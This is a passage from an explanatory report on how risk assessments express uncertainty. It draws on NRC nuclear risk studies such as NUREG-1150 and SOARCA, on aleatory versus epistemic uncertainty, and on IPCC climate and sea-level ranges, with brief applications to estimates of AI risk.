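But most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, and Budescu and colleagues think words are useful when experts disagree, because people who would never agree on 75% can agree on "likely". Printing a range beside the word, rather than an exact figure, also reduces the risk of false precision. Readers do notice how precise a statement is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower ranges themselves, and for "very likely" these were 11 percentage points wide instead of 23.

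Budescu therefore recommends keeping the seven main words and always printing a range beside them. The range would normally be the one in the table, but authors could narrow it when they knew more. He also wants new boundaries that don't overlap and that match ordinary usage. The case for printing the range is much stronger than for new boundaries, since experiments in 17 languages support it and printing the range doesn't change the meaning of terms in earlier reports.

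Verma, Howgego and Padma reported differing reactions to the 2014 study from two IPCC authors. Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author, thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change, arguing that officials from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood the terms, because people who misread a word usually think they have understood it and so have no reason to object.

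The IPCC's practical objection, that printing a number beside every term would be too cumbersome, applies more to a report with thousands of graded findings than to a risk assessment with a handful of headline estimates. Such an assessment has room for a number beside each term. It should also give its own estimate, not just the limits of a category. Developer A, for instance, could write "a very small probability: median 0.1%, with an 80% credible interval of 0.01% to 1%".

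## Why does nuclear risk assessment report a mean with the 5th and 95th percentiles?

The main result of a nuclear risk assessment is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. Nuclear engineers usually state it with several numbers, and they don't use a scale of likelihood words. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accident risk at five American plants, uses the same four numbers throughout. For Unit 1 of the Surry plant in Virginia, it gives these figures for core damage from internal events, which in this study exclude fires and earthquakes.

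| Measure | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 147,000 years |
| Median | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,000 years |
| Mean | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 years |
| 95th percentile | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,700 years |

The NRC compares the mean with its own limits and uses the percentiles to judge how much the uncertainty affects that comparison.

### Error factors

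Analysts first estimate the failure rates of individual components, such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, from the plant's own records and industry databases. Each rate is uncertain, so they give it a probability distribution, often lognormal. They commonly state its spread as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median.

Suppose a pump has a median failure probability of 0.1% and an error factor of 10. Its 95th percentile is then 1% and its 5th is 0.01%. The error factor gives σ, and σ gives the mean in the same way as for Developers A and B:

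σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For the pump, σ is 2.303 / 1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is 0.1% × e^0.98, or about 0.27%. The table gives the results for other error factors.

| Error factor | σ | Mean divided by median | Percentile where the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63rd |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd |
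| 224 | 3.29 | 224 | 95th |
| 1,000 | 4.20 | 6,700 | 98th |

The mean is higher than the 95th percentile when the error factor is above about 224. The distribution that Developers A and B share has an error factor of about 19, well below that point.

### From a failed diesel generator to a core damage frequency

Analysts use two kinds of diagram to work out how the component failures combine. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Together the trees yield thousands of "cut sets", each a combination of failures that would lead to core damage.

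The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to NUREG-1150, works through one of Surry's cut sets. The plant loses power from the grid, and two of the site's three emergency diesel generators fail to start. The third works, but it supplies the other reactor. A steam-driven pump can still provide cooling water, but a relief valve sticks open and the pump's tank runs dry after about an hour. The operators don't open the valve to the backup tank, nobody restores power in time, and the water covering the core boils away.

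| Event | Value in one sample |
|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.0994 per year |
| Diesel generator 1 fails to start | 0.0133 |
| Diesel generator 2 works and supplies the other reactor | 0.966 |
| Diesel generator 3 fails to start | 0.0133 |
| Nobody restores grid power within an hour | 0.44 |
| Nobody restores a diesel generator within an hour | 0.90 |
| Relief valves on the reactor's cooling system close properly | 0.973 |
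| A relief valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 |
| Operators fail to open the valve to the backup tank | 0.0762 |
| All of the above (product) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year |

This cut set is one of 216 in a single accident sequence, whose total frequency is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Including the other sequences that leave the plant in the same condition raises the total to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Adding the frequencies of all other routes to core damage gives the core damage frequency for this sample.

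The NRC drew 200 such samples for its Surry risk calculation. For each one, a computer picked a new value for every uncertain input from that input's distribution and worked through the trees again. This is called Monte Carlo sampling. The NRC used a variant, Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer samples because it divides each distribution into bands of equal probability and draws from every band. The 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ in the example is a tenth of the average over all 200 samples, so some of the others must have been far higher.

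The mean is the average of the results. If an analyst sorts 200 results from lowest to highest, the tenth is roughly the 5th percentile and the 190th is roughly the 95th. The interval between these percentiles reflects only the uncertainties that analysts expressed as distributions, including some distributions that expert panels supplied where data were scarce.

A mean estimated from samples also has a sampling error. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, advise analysts to calculate the standard error of the mean and keep adding samples until it is small or stops changing much. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of samples. With 200 ordinary random samples from a distribution like Surry's, it would be about 10% of the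 mean.

Surry's published distribution isn't exactly lognormal, because the 95th percentile is 5.7 times the median but the median is only 3.4 times the 5th percentile. With an error factor of 5.7, the formulas still give a mean of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the NRC's figure.

### When two components share an uncertain failure rate

In the sample above, both failed diesel generators have the same failure probability, 0.0133. If analysts estimated both probabilities from the same data, the computer should draw one value per sample and use it for both generators, because the true value is the same for both, as with the two pumps in the earlier example. Nuclear engineers call this link the state-of-knowledge correlation.

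Drawing separate values makes the estimate too low, and the variance of the shared value determines by how much. If X is the uncertain failure probability of each component, the probability that both fail is X², and its average is

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies the means and leaves out the variance. For a lognormal distribution, the correct answer is larger by a factor of e^(σ²), which is about 7 at an error factor of 10. Two of the pumps described earlier, each with a mean failure probability of 0.27%, would appear to fail together 7 times in a million, when the correct figure is 50. For three pumps, the factor is e^(3σ²), which is more than 350.

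Drouin and colleagues give an example with less uncertainty, in which a system fails if two motor-operated valves both fail to open. Independent sampling gives a mean of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. It also understates the variance by a factor of about 50, so the interval is much too narrow. The interval can be too narrow even when the linked components belong to different cut sets.

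The mistake can also remove accidents from the model. To keep the calculation manageable, analysts discard cut sets with frequencies below some threshold, such as 10⁻⁹ per year. If they apply the threshold before allowing for the correlation, they may discard cut sets that would be above it once the correlation is included.

Common-cause failure is a separate problem from the state-of-knowledge correlation, and a model needs to include both. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components, as when a technician makes the same mistake on two pumps. The state-of-knowledge correlation applies even if the pumps fail for unrelated reasons, because it concerns what analysts know about them. It can also cover more components, since a single uncertain failure rate might apply to every pump of that type in the plant, while a common-cause group might include only the pumps in one system.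 The correlation matters less as engineers collect separate data for different groups of components.

Drouin and colleagues note that it is often easier to include the correlation than to prove that it doesn't matter. The correlation also matters when AI developers multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards. If two safeguards had the same failure probability, and it was as uncertain as the risk that Developers A and B estimated, treating the safeguards as independent would understate the chance of both failing by a factor of about 25.

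### From medians in 1975 to means in 1990

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) reported medians with bounds rather than means, according to the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the two studies. Both studies covered the Surry plant, and their results for that plant show how a change of central value can mislead.

The 1975 estimate of Surry's core damage frequency was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The right comparison is with the 1990 median, 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is half as large. Using the 1990 mean, 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, would make it look as if the risk fell by only 13%.

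Even the right comparison mixes changes at the plant with changes in the analysis. Surry's owners had connected several safety systems of its two reactors so that either could use the other's equipment. The NRC estimated that these connections cut the core damage frequency by about a factor of three. Meanwhile, analysts had discovered that the seals on reactor coolant pumps could fail, and they had increased their estimate of how often small leaks start by a factor of ten. The NRC concluded that changes to equipment and procedures had probably made the plant safer, but the two studies' ranges still overlapped considerably.

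The later study added the mean but kept the median so readers could still compare its results with older work. More effort also went into analyzing the uncertainty. Sandia National Laboratories' *Analysis of core damage frequency*, the detailed study behind the Surry results, describes its uncertainty analysis and presentation as much improved over a version published in 1986.

### Why the NRC compares the mean with a limit

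In August 1986 the NRC's commissioners adopted safety goals that set the acceptable risk to the public from a nuclear plant at 0.1% of the other risks people face. Calculating deaths from an accident takes far more modelling than calculating how often the core is damaged, so NRC staff generally use two substitutes. They use core damage frequency in place of the risk of a later death from cancer, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material in place of the risk of a prompt death.

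These substitutes are central to Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence. The first version was the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), and a third revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), keeps the same general approach. An owner calculates the plant's core damage and early release frequencies, and how much the change would raise them, then compares the means with the guide's acceptance limits. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months, so anyone relying on the guide should check which revision is in force.)

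Drouin and colleagues give several reasons for using the mean. One is consistency, since the NRC intended its safety goals to be compared with means. The mean is also the usual quantity in decision theory, and unlike the median, it reflects how large the values in the upper tail are.

A fleet of 100 reactors, all with Surry's distribution, illustrates the decision-theory argument. The expected number of core damage accidents per year would be 100 times the mean, or one accident every 250 years. Someone who used the median would expect one every 435 years, which is too optimistic. The mean gives the correct expected number even if all the reactors share the same unknown frequency.

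Means also have the practical advantage that they add up, as Surry's internal-event results show. The frequencies below are in accidents per million reactor-years.

| Type of accident | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Long loss of all AC power | 8.2 | 22 |
| Short loss of all AC power | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Loss of coolant | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Other disturbances | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.74 | 1.8 |
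| Failure to shut the reactor down | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Coolant leak that bypasses the containment | 0.049 | 1.6 |
| Sum of the rows | 15.6 | 40.4 |
| NRC's figure for the total | 23 | 40 |

The means for each type of accident add up to the total, apart from rounding. The medians add up to only two-thirds of the total, because a sample with an unusually high value for one type raises the total even when the other types are near their medians. An analyst who reported only medians couldn't say what share of the risk came from power failures.

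The NRC's screening rules depend on such shares. Drouin and colleagues let analysts drop an accident sequence if it contributes less than 1% of the mean core damage frequency for its type of hazard, as long as everything they drop adds up to less than 5%. The second condition stops analysts from splitting a large risk into small pieces and discarding them one by one.

### What the percentiles add

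A mean below a limit doesn't guarantee that the true frequency is below it. Surry's mean of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is well under an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁴, but its 95th percentile is above that limit. If the distribution is close to lognormal, the true frequency has roughly an 8% probability of exceeding the limit. A plant with the same mean and an error factor of 2 would have almost no chance of exceeding it, so a regulator could reasonably treat the two plants differently.

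The percentiles also help show which differences between plants are significant, which a ranking by means would hide. In NUREG-1150, the 95th percentile is between 10 and 100 times the 5th for each of the five plants, and many of the ranges overlap. The NRC considers the difference between Surry and Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee, not very significant, but it has fairly high confidence that Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, has a lower core damage frequency than either.

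Grand Gulf also shows the danger of quoting a very low central value alone. Its median core damage frequency is about one in a million per year, but its 95th percentile is above one in 100,000. The NRC advises caution with any estimate below one in 100,000, partly because the models leave out some events.

The mean and percentiles inform a licensing decision but don't determine it. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rest only on the numbers, from "risk-informed" ones, which also take other safeguards into account. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change must normally comply with existing regulations, preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and raise risk only slightly, if at all. The owner should also monitor its effects. The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk, but it chose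 the stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry.

### When the tail sets the mean

The mean's sensitivity to high values is also its main weakness, because the mean that a regulator compares with a limit can depend mostly on values nobody can check against experience.

This happens with one of Surry's accident types, the coolant leak that bypasses the containment. Its 95th percentile is about 140,000 times its 5th, and its mean is 33 times its median. It is a negligible part of the plant's risk if judged by the medians, but it contributes 4% of the core damage frequency if judged by the means. This type of accident is particularly dangerous because the leak is outside the building meant to contain the radioactive material.

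Earthquakes are a more serious case. The NRC calculated Surry's seismic core damage frequency twice, once with earthquake hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body. The two calculations were otherwise identical.

| Source of the earthquake hazard | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
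| Livermore | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| EPRI | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The medians differ by a factor of 2.5 and the means by nearly 5. Livermore's team had allowed for wide uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, while EPRI's had allowed for very little and concentrated on mapping earthquake zones in detail. With Livermore's figures, the mean risk from earthquakes is three times that from all internal events combined, but with EPRI's it is lower than that from internal events. Whether a plant appears to meet a limit could therefore depend on which team supplied the hazard estimate.

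Wide distributions also make the mean hard to calculate. At an error factor of 100, the standard error after 200 ordinary random samples would be more than three times the mean. Most sets of 200 samples would give a mean that is too low, because they would contain too few of the very high values that determine it.

Reporting the median instead of the mean would not reduce the risk in the tail. If there is a 5% chance that a plant is fifty times as dangerous as the median estimate, the people living nearby bear that risk whether or not the headline number includes it. Using the median would also reward an analyst who knew very little about a hazard, since extra uncertainty in the tail would never count against the plant.

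The problem is also milder in most nuclear assessments than these examples suggest. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC staff paper that found the mean typically lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal distribution, this corresponds to an error factor of about 6 to 16. The staff recommended using the mean together with a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change the most important uncertain assumptions and see how much the result changes.

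This reply works less well as the error factor grows. At an error factor of 10, a reader can treat the mean as a somewhat cautious central estimate. At 100, the mean is 50 times the median and largely reflects a judgment about extreme cases. A reader can at least see this from the percentiles, by checking how close the mean is to the upper end of the interval. The analyst should then explain what would have to be true for the risk to be so high, and recalculate the mean under a different assumption about the tail. The NRC did this recalculation for Surry when it published both earthquake results instead of averaging them.

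## How are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty kept apart?

Surry's percentiles describe epistemic uncertainty about the core damage frequency, while the frequency itself represents aleatory uncertainty about when an accident will happen. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls this approach "probability of frequency".

### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick wanted to settle an old argument about what "probability" means. They thought the two sides were right about different things, so they gave each thing its own word. A frequency is the result of a repeated experiment, even an imagined one, such as running the same plant for millions of years. A probability measures how confident someone is, given the evidence. To define the scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident of something as of drawing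 a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives it a probability of 0.632.

The two ideas can be combined when the frequency is unknown. The model describes how often accidents happen, and a probability distribution over that frequency expresses the analysts' uncertainty about it. Averaging over the distribution gives a single probability for the next trial, as with the NRC's biased coin, but nobody can recover the distribution from that probability alone.

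Most risk studies cover accidents of many sizes, so they use a risk curve, which shows how often accidents cause at least a given level of damage. If the frequencies are uncertain, the analysts draw a family of curves, one for each chosen percentile. At any level of damage, they are 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the one on the 90th-percentile curve. According to Kaplan and Garrick, anyone who presents a single risk curve is invariably asked how confident they are in it, and a family of curves lets them answer precisely.

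The format requires an event that people can at least imagine repeating. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) used a plain probability instead for a "one shot" event such as a mission to Mars. It isn't obvious which format suits a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### Two possible accident frequencies

Suppose a plant's analysts give a 50% probability to each of two accident frequencies, 0.1 and 0.001 a year. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The analysts' overall probability of an accident is the average of the chances at the two frequencies. Putting the average frequency, 0.0505 a year, into the formula gives too high a figure.

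| Period | Chance if λ is 0.1 | Chance if λ is 0.001 | Average of the two chances | Chance if λ is 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 63% | 1.0% | 32% | 40% |
| 100 years | 99.995% | 9.5% | 55% | 99.4% |

The chance of an accident in ten years is 32%, the average of the two chances. The 40% would be right if the plant's frequency were known to be 0.0505, but the analysts don't think it is 0.0505. The 40% is higher because the average frequency includes every accident, and at the higher frequency some decades would have two or three. When calculating the chance of at least one accident, each of those decades counts only once.

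Surry's analysts can ignore this problem because even the plant's 95th percentile gives only about a 0.5% chance over 40 years, and the formula is almost a straight line for such small chances. The error matters when the possible frequencies are high or the period is long, as in some estimates of AI risk. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying* points out that compounding a 5% annual risk to 95% over 60 years is valid only under fairly specific conditions. If the 5% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a 10% annual risk and no risk at all, the chance over 60 years is about 50%.

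Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average can also make a risk look too small. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe a structure with an average strength of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both follow bell curves, the structure has a 0.27% probability of failing. If the engineers are unsure of the average strength and think 45 and 55 equally likely, the failure probability is either 1.0% or 0.06%. The average of those two probabilities is 0.54%, twice what the engineers would get by using 50. Li and colleagues say that the theory is well understood but that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

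### The two-loop calculation

Analysts can keep the two apart by running one Monte Carlo simulation inside another. For the plant above, the outer loop draws a frequency of either 0.1 or 0.001. The inner loop then simulates thousands of ten-year periods at that frequency and records the share with at least one accident. That share is near 63% for about half of the outer draws and near 1% for the rest.

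In a single loop, which the AI safety organisation SaferAI uses in its risk models, the computer draws a new frequency for every simulated decade. The overall answer is still 32%, but the output is a list of decades with and without accidents, so nobody could tell from it that the analysts were considering two very different frequencies.

The two loops also show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. If an accident counts as 1 and no accident as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.218. Knowing the frequency would reduce this to 0.121 on average, so chance accounts for 56% of the variance and ignorance of the frequency for 44%. Perfect research would replace the estimate of 32% with either 63% or 1%. This would remove the 44%, but the owner still wouldn't know whether an accident would happen.

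Experience can also help analysts judge which frequency is correct. After ten years without an accident, they should reduce their belief in the higher frequency from 50% to 27%, which lowers the chance of an accident in the next ten years to 18%. If there had been at least one accident, their belief in the higher frequency would rise to 98% and the chance for the next decade to 62%. At a plant whose frequency was already known, neither history would change the estimate.

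Real models have many uncertain inputs. Muramatsu, Himi and Amagasa, in *Development of a Computational Framework of Uncertainty Analysis for Level 2 PSA*, set out a version for the amount of radioactive material that escapes after core damage:

1. Draw values for the epistemic uncertainties, which fix the median of each uncertain quantity.
2. Draw values that vary by chance around those medians.
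3. Work through the event trees to find how often the containment fails in each way, and how much material escapes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the results into one curve that gives the frequency of releases above each size.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to produce many curves. At each release size, take the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

The Surry core damage calculation had only an outer loop. Its event trees and fault trees already describe chance, as Drouin and colleagues say of PRA models in general, so analysts can multiply the probabilities to get a frequency without simulating individual accidents.

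### Weather and model parameters at Peach Bottom

The NRC separated the two kinds of uncertainty in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), a study of what severe accidents would do to people living near nuclear plants. One accident it modeled was a long loss of AC power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with no successful action to limit the damage. The harm depends partly on the weather, which affects how the radioactive material spreads. The original study treated the weather as aleatory, simulated the accident under many weather conditions and reported the average.

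In *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues (2014) added the epistemic part. They gave a distribution to each of 21 parameters in the model of events inside the plant and each of 20 parameter groups in the model of effects outside it. Of the 900 plant model runs they started with different parameter values, 865 finished. For each finished run, they calculated the effects outside the plant and averaged them over the weather, so the weather trials served as the inner loop.

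The results below are the probability that a person living near the plant eventually dies of cancer because of the accident, if the accident happens. (The NRC put the frequency of the accident at about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.)

| Measure | Within 10 miles | Within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Median | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

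These percentiles show only the epistemic uncertainty, because each run averages over the weather. Ghosh and colleagues also plotted curves that include the variation in weather.

Excluding weather variation from the percentiles made it easier to see which research would help. Three inputs mattered most: how fast radioactive particles settle on dry ground, how often a relief valve sticks open, and how likely a given dose is to cause a fatal cancer. Together with three others, they explained between 26% and 75% of the variance, depending on the statistical method. Better data on the valves and settling speeds could therefore narrow the range considerably. Such data could also shift the range, since Ghosh and colleagues describe the data behind two of the valve distributions as "sparse to non-existent". They trust the range more than the relative likelihood of the values inside it.

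In 87% of the runs, the risk of death soon after the accident was zero. It was above zero only when a small share of the parameter samples was combined with a small share of the weather trials. Within five miles of the plant, the mean risk was 1 × 10⁻⁸ even though the 95th percentile was zero. A local emergency planner who saw only the averages over the weather couldn't tell that the danger was confined to a few kinds of weather.

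### Is the distinction real?

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Uncertainty about the weather can therefore fall into either category. Nobody can forecast the wind for an accident at an unknown future date, so that uncertainty is aleatory, but on the day itself a forecaster could remove much of it.

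Other fields define the two terms differently. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, cite ecologists who class even inherent randomness as epistemic, arguing that a process looks random only because people know too little about it. In machine learning, researchers use the two words for so many different quantities that their basis for designing and testing methods is weak, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

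Whether analysts class uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic can change the published percentiles. A panel of earthquake and risk specialists argued this in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a critique of guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). One analyst might model earthquakes as striking at random across a region. Another might model many individual faults, each with an uncertain position and size. Since little is known about the faults, both would reach about the same mean hazard. But the second analyst would class far more of the uncertainty as epistemic, so that analyst's percentile curves would be further apart, and even the median would differ. The SSHAC conceded that the division was "somewhat arbitrary".

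Counting part of the uncertainty as aleatory can make the published interval much narrower, even though the analysts have learned nothing new. Muramatsu and colleagues gave their release estimates an error factor of 10, which puts the 95th percentile at 100 times the 5th. If half the variance on the logarithmic scale counts as aleatory, a share they thought might be reasonable, the 95th percentile is only about 26 times the 5th.

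The panel therefore preferred to base decisions on the mean. It compared this to betting on a coin, where a sensible person would accept the same odds before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it, when the coin is still covered and the uncertainty is epistemic.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accept that the modeller decides which uncertainties are aleatory and which are epistemic, but they still find the distinction useful because it shows which uncertainties further study could reduce. More importantly, in their view, a shared unknown can link events that would otherwise be independent, as in the state-of-knowledge correlation. Such links arise across a fleet of plants but not in a single bet on a coin.

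Suppose ten plants run for ten years. In the first version, half the plants in the industry have an accident frequency of 0.1 per year and half have 0.001, and the ten are a random selection. In the second, all ten share a design and a single unknown frequency, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. In both versions, each plant has a 32% chance of an accident, and the expected number of accidents is about five. But the chance that the whole fleet avoids an accident is 2% in the first version and 45% in the second. An analyst who treated the shared unknown frequency as random variation between plants would therefore estimate that chance at 2% instead of 45%.

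This is a good answer to the claim that the categories don't matter, but the percentiles still depend just as much on the model. Analysts can address this by listing which inputs they treated as chance. They can also move a doubtful input from one category to the other and see whether the conclusions change, a test that the American laboratory PNNL set out to apply to a reactor safety study.

The panel allowed an exception to its preference for the mean. Citing a 1995 study by Veneziano, it argued that decisions should depend on the mean hazard alone only if that mean is likely to stay stable during the life of the project. If new research could push the estimate above a regulatory limit, the owner might have to strengthen a finished building at great expense, while a lower estimate would save little. Building more strongly from the start can then be worthwhile. To make that choice, the owner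 needs to know how much of the uncertainty could be resolved by further research.

### What a single mixed interval hides

Suppose the owner of the ten identical plants asks for a 90% interval for the number of accidents in the next ten years. If the accident frequency is 0.1, the interval is 5 to 15. If it is 0.001, the interval is 0 to 1. A single-loop simulation combines the two cases and would give an interval of 0 to 14. From that interval, the owner might reasonably plan for a handful of accidents, although the chance of two, three or four is less than 2%.

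Given the separate intervals, the owner would have reason to spend a great deal on finding out which frequency is right, and the first year or two of operation would provide strong evidence. The interval of 0 to 14 doesn't show this, because it would look much the same if the frequency were well known and the number of accidents varied a lot from decade to decade. In that case, more research would waste money that the owner should spend on safety equipment or insurance.

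Separate results are easy to misread too. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) shows with simple examples that a two-loop simulation can mislead readers about the bounds on a probability. For one of the plants, the two loops give chances of 1% and 63%. A reader might take 63% as a cautious estimate of the chance of an accident, when the analysts' overall probability is 32%. Analysts who publish the two-loop range should print their overall probability beside it.

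## How do the two fields handle uncertainty that their models leave out?

Both loops of a two-loop simulation run inside the same model, so they can't show what the model leaves out. An accident missing from the event tree has a probability of zero in every sample. Climate models have the same weakness when they all omit the same process. Climate scientists and nuclear engineers have tried four remedies: widening the interval, lowering the probability attached to the interval, publishing a second range, and describing the omission in words.

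### Why the IPCC called a 90% model range "likely"

For the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, research groups ran their climate models on the same scenarios. In the scenario with the highest emissions, RCP8.5, the models gave an average warming of 3.7°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C. The IPCC assumed a bell curve and took 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average, which gave a 5–95% range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C. It called this range "likely" instead of "very likely", so it claimed a probability of at least 66% instead of at least 90%.

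One reason was that the models hadn't been chosen to cover all the possibilities, so the spread among them didn't measure uncertainty about the real climate. There was also a separate estimate, from several lines of evidence, of how strongly the Earth warms while carbon dioxide is still rising. Its "likely" range matched the models' 5–95% range, so the warming projections were also labelled "likely". The lower probability also allowed for uncertainty about how much each scenario would change the Earth's energy balance.

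Models can also share errors. Almost all of these models left out nitrate aerosols, particles that cool the planet and that the IPCC expected to increase substantially. Adding more models that also omitted them wouldn't have corrected the average or widened the spread.

The terms used for the chance of passing a given temperature were similarly cautious. The table compares the share of models that passed each temperature by 2081–2100 with the term chosen for it. Warming is relative to 1850–1900, and RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 are scenarios with intermediate emissions.

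| Outcome | Share of models | Term that would fit the share | Term the authors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2°C in RCP6.0 | 100% | Virtually certain | Likely (high confidence) |
| Above 2°C in RCP4.5 | 79% | Likely | More likely than not (medium confidence) |
| Above 4°C in RCP8.5 | 62% | More likely than not | About as likely as not (medium confidence) |

Assigning a lower probability to the same range has much the same effect as widening the range. If warming in RCP8.5 follows a bell curve and the range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C holds exactly 66% of the probability, the standard deviation is 1.2°C, compared with 0.7°C if the range holds 90%. A 90% range would then run from about 1.7°C to 5.7°C. But this calculation depends on assuming a bell curve, and the likely ranges were described as expert assessments that "are not probabilistic".

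The new label also didn't cover everything the models left out. The modellers set carbon dioxide concentrations in advance, so the range excludes uncertainty about how much of the emitted gas stays in the air. The IPCC had included this uncertainty in 2007 by widening the interval, which is the main reason the 2007 range is wider than the 2013 one. The 2007 likely range ran from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it, or 2.2°C to 5.9°C for an average of 3.7°C.

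### Ice sheets and the low-confidence range

Sea level was a harder problem because parts of the Antarctic ice sheet rest on the seabed and might collapse, and the IPCC couldn't estimate the probability. In 2013 it left a collapse out of its likely range for sea level rise and described it in words. According to a table note reproduced by GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, the IPCC had medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century.

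Bamber and colleagues (2019) collected estimates from ice-sheet experts through a formal elicitation. The resulting 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions extended above 2 metres, more than twice the highest value in the Fifth Assessment Report.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report based its main sea-level projection only on processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence, and called the resulting range likely. It also drew a second, low-confidence range in a paler shade, which added the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and a model of marine ice-cliff instability, the idea that tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them had gone. Under high emissions, the main range for 2100 is roughly 0.6 to 1.0 metres and the low-confidence range is roughly 0.6 to 1.6 metres. The second range is higher only at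 its upper end, which fits the comment on RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, that this uncertainty goes in one direction.

The IPCC also wrote a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", a description of how a severe outcome could come about. In it, floating ice shelves break up early, Antarctic ice retreats abruptly, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected, which together could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. A graph in the Synthesis Report shows the storyline as a dashed line at the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections, with a note that it isn't part of a likely range. A planner can read off the height of the line but not the chance of exceeding it, because the IPCC didn't have enough confidence to endorse the 17% that the percentile seems to imply.

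Observations can't yet show which range is better. Sea level since 2007 has been consistent with the Fifth Assessment Report's projections, according to *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*. That is a useful check on the ordinary causes of sea-level rise, but it provides little evidence about a collapse later in the century.

### Probability boxes

The IPCC built its low-confidence range with a probability box, or p-box, which gives the lowest and highest probability that a quantity exceeds each possible value. Analysts use one when they have several probability distributions and no good basis for choosing between them. Suppose one method gives a 5% chance that the sea rises by more than 1.5 metres and another gives 20%. The p-box would give a range of 5% to 20%. An equally weighted average would give 12.5%, which looks more exact but depends on the choice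 of weights.

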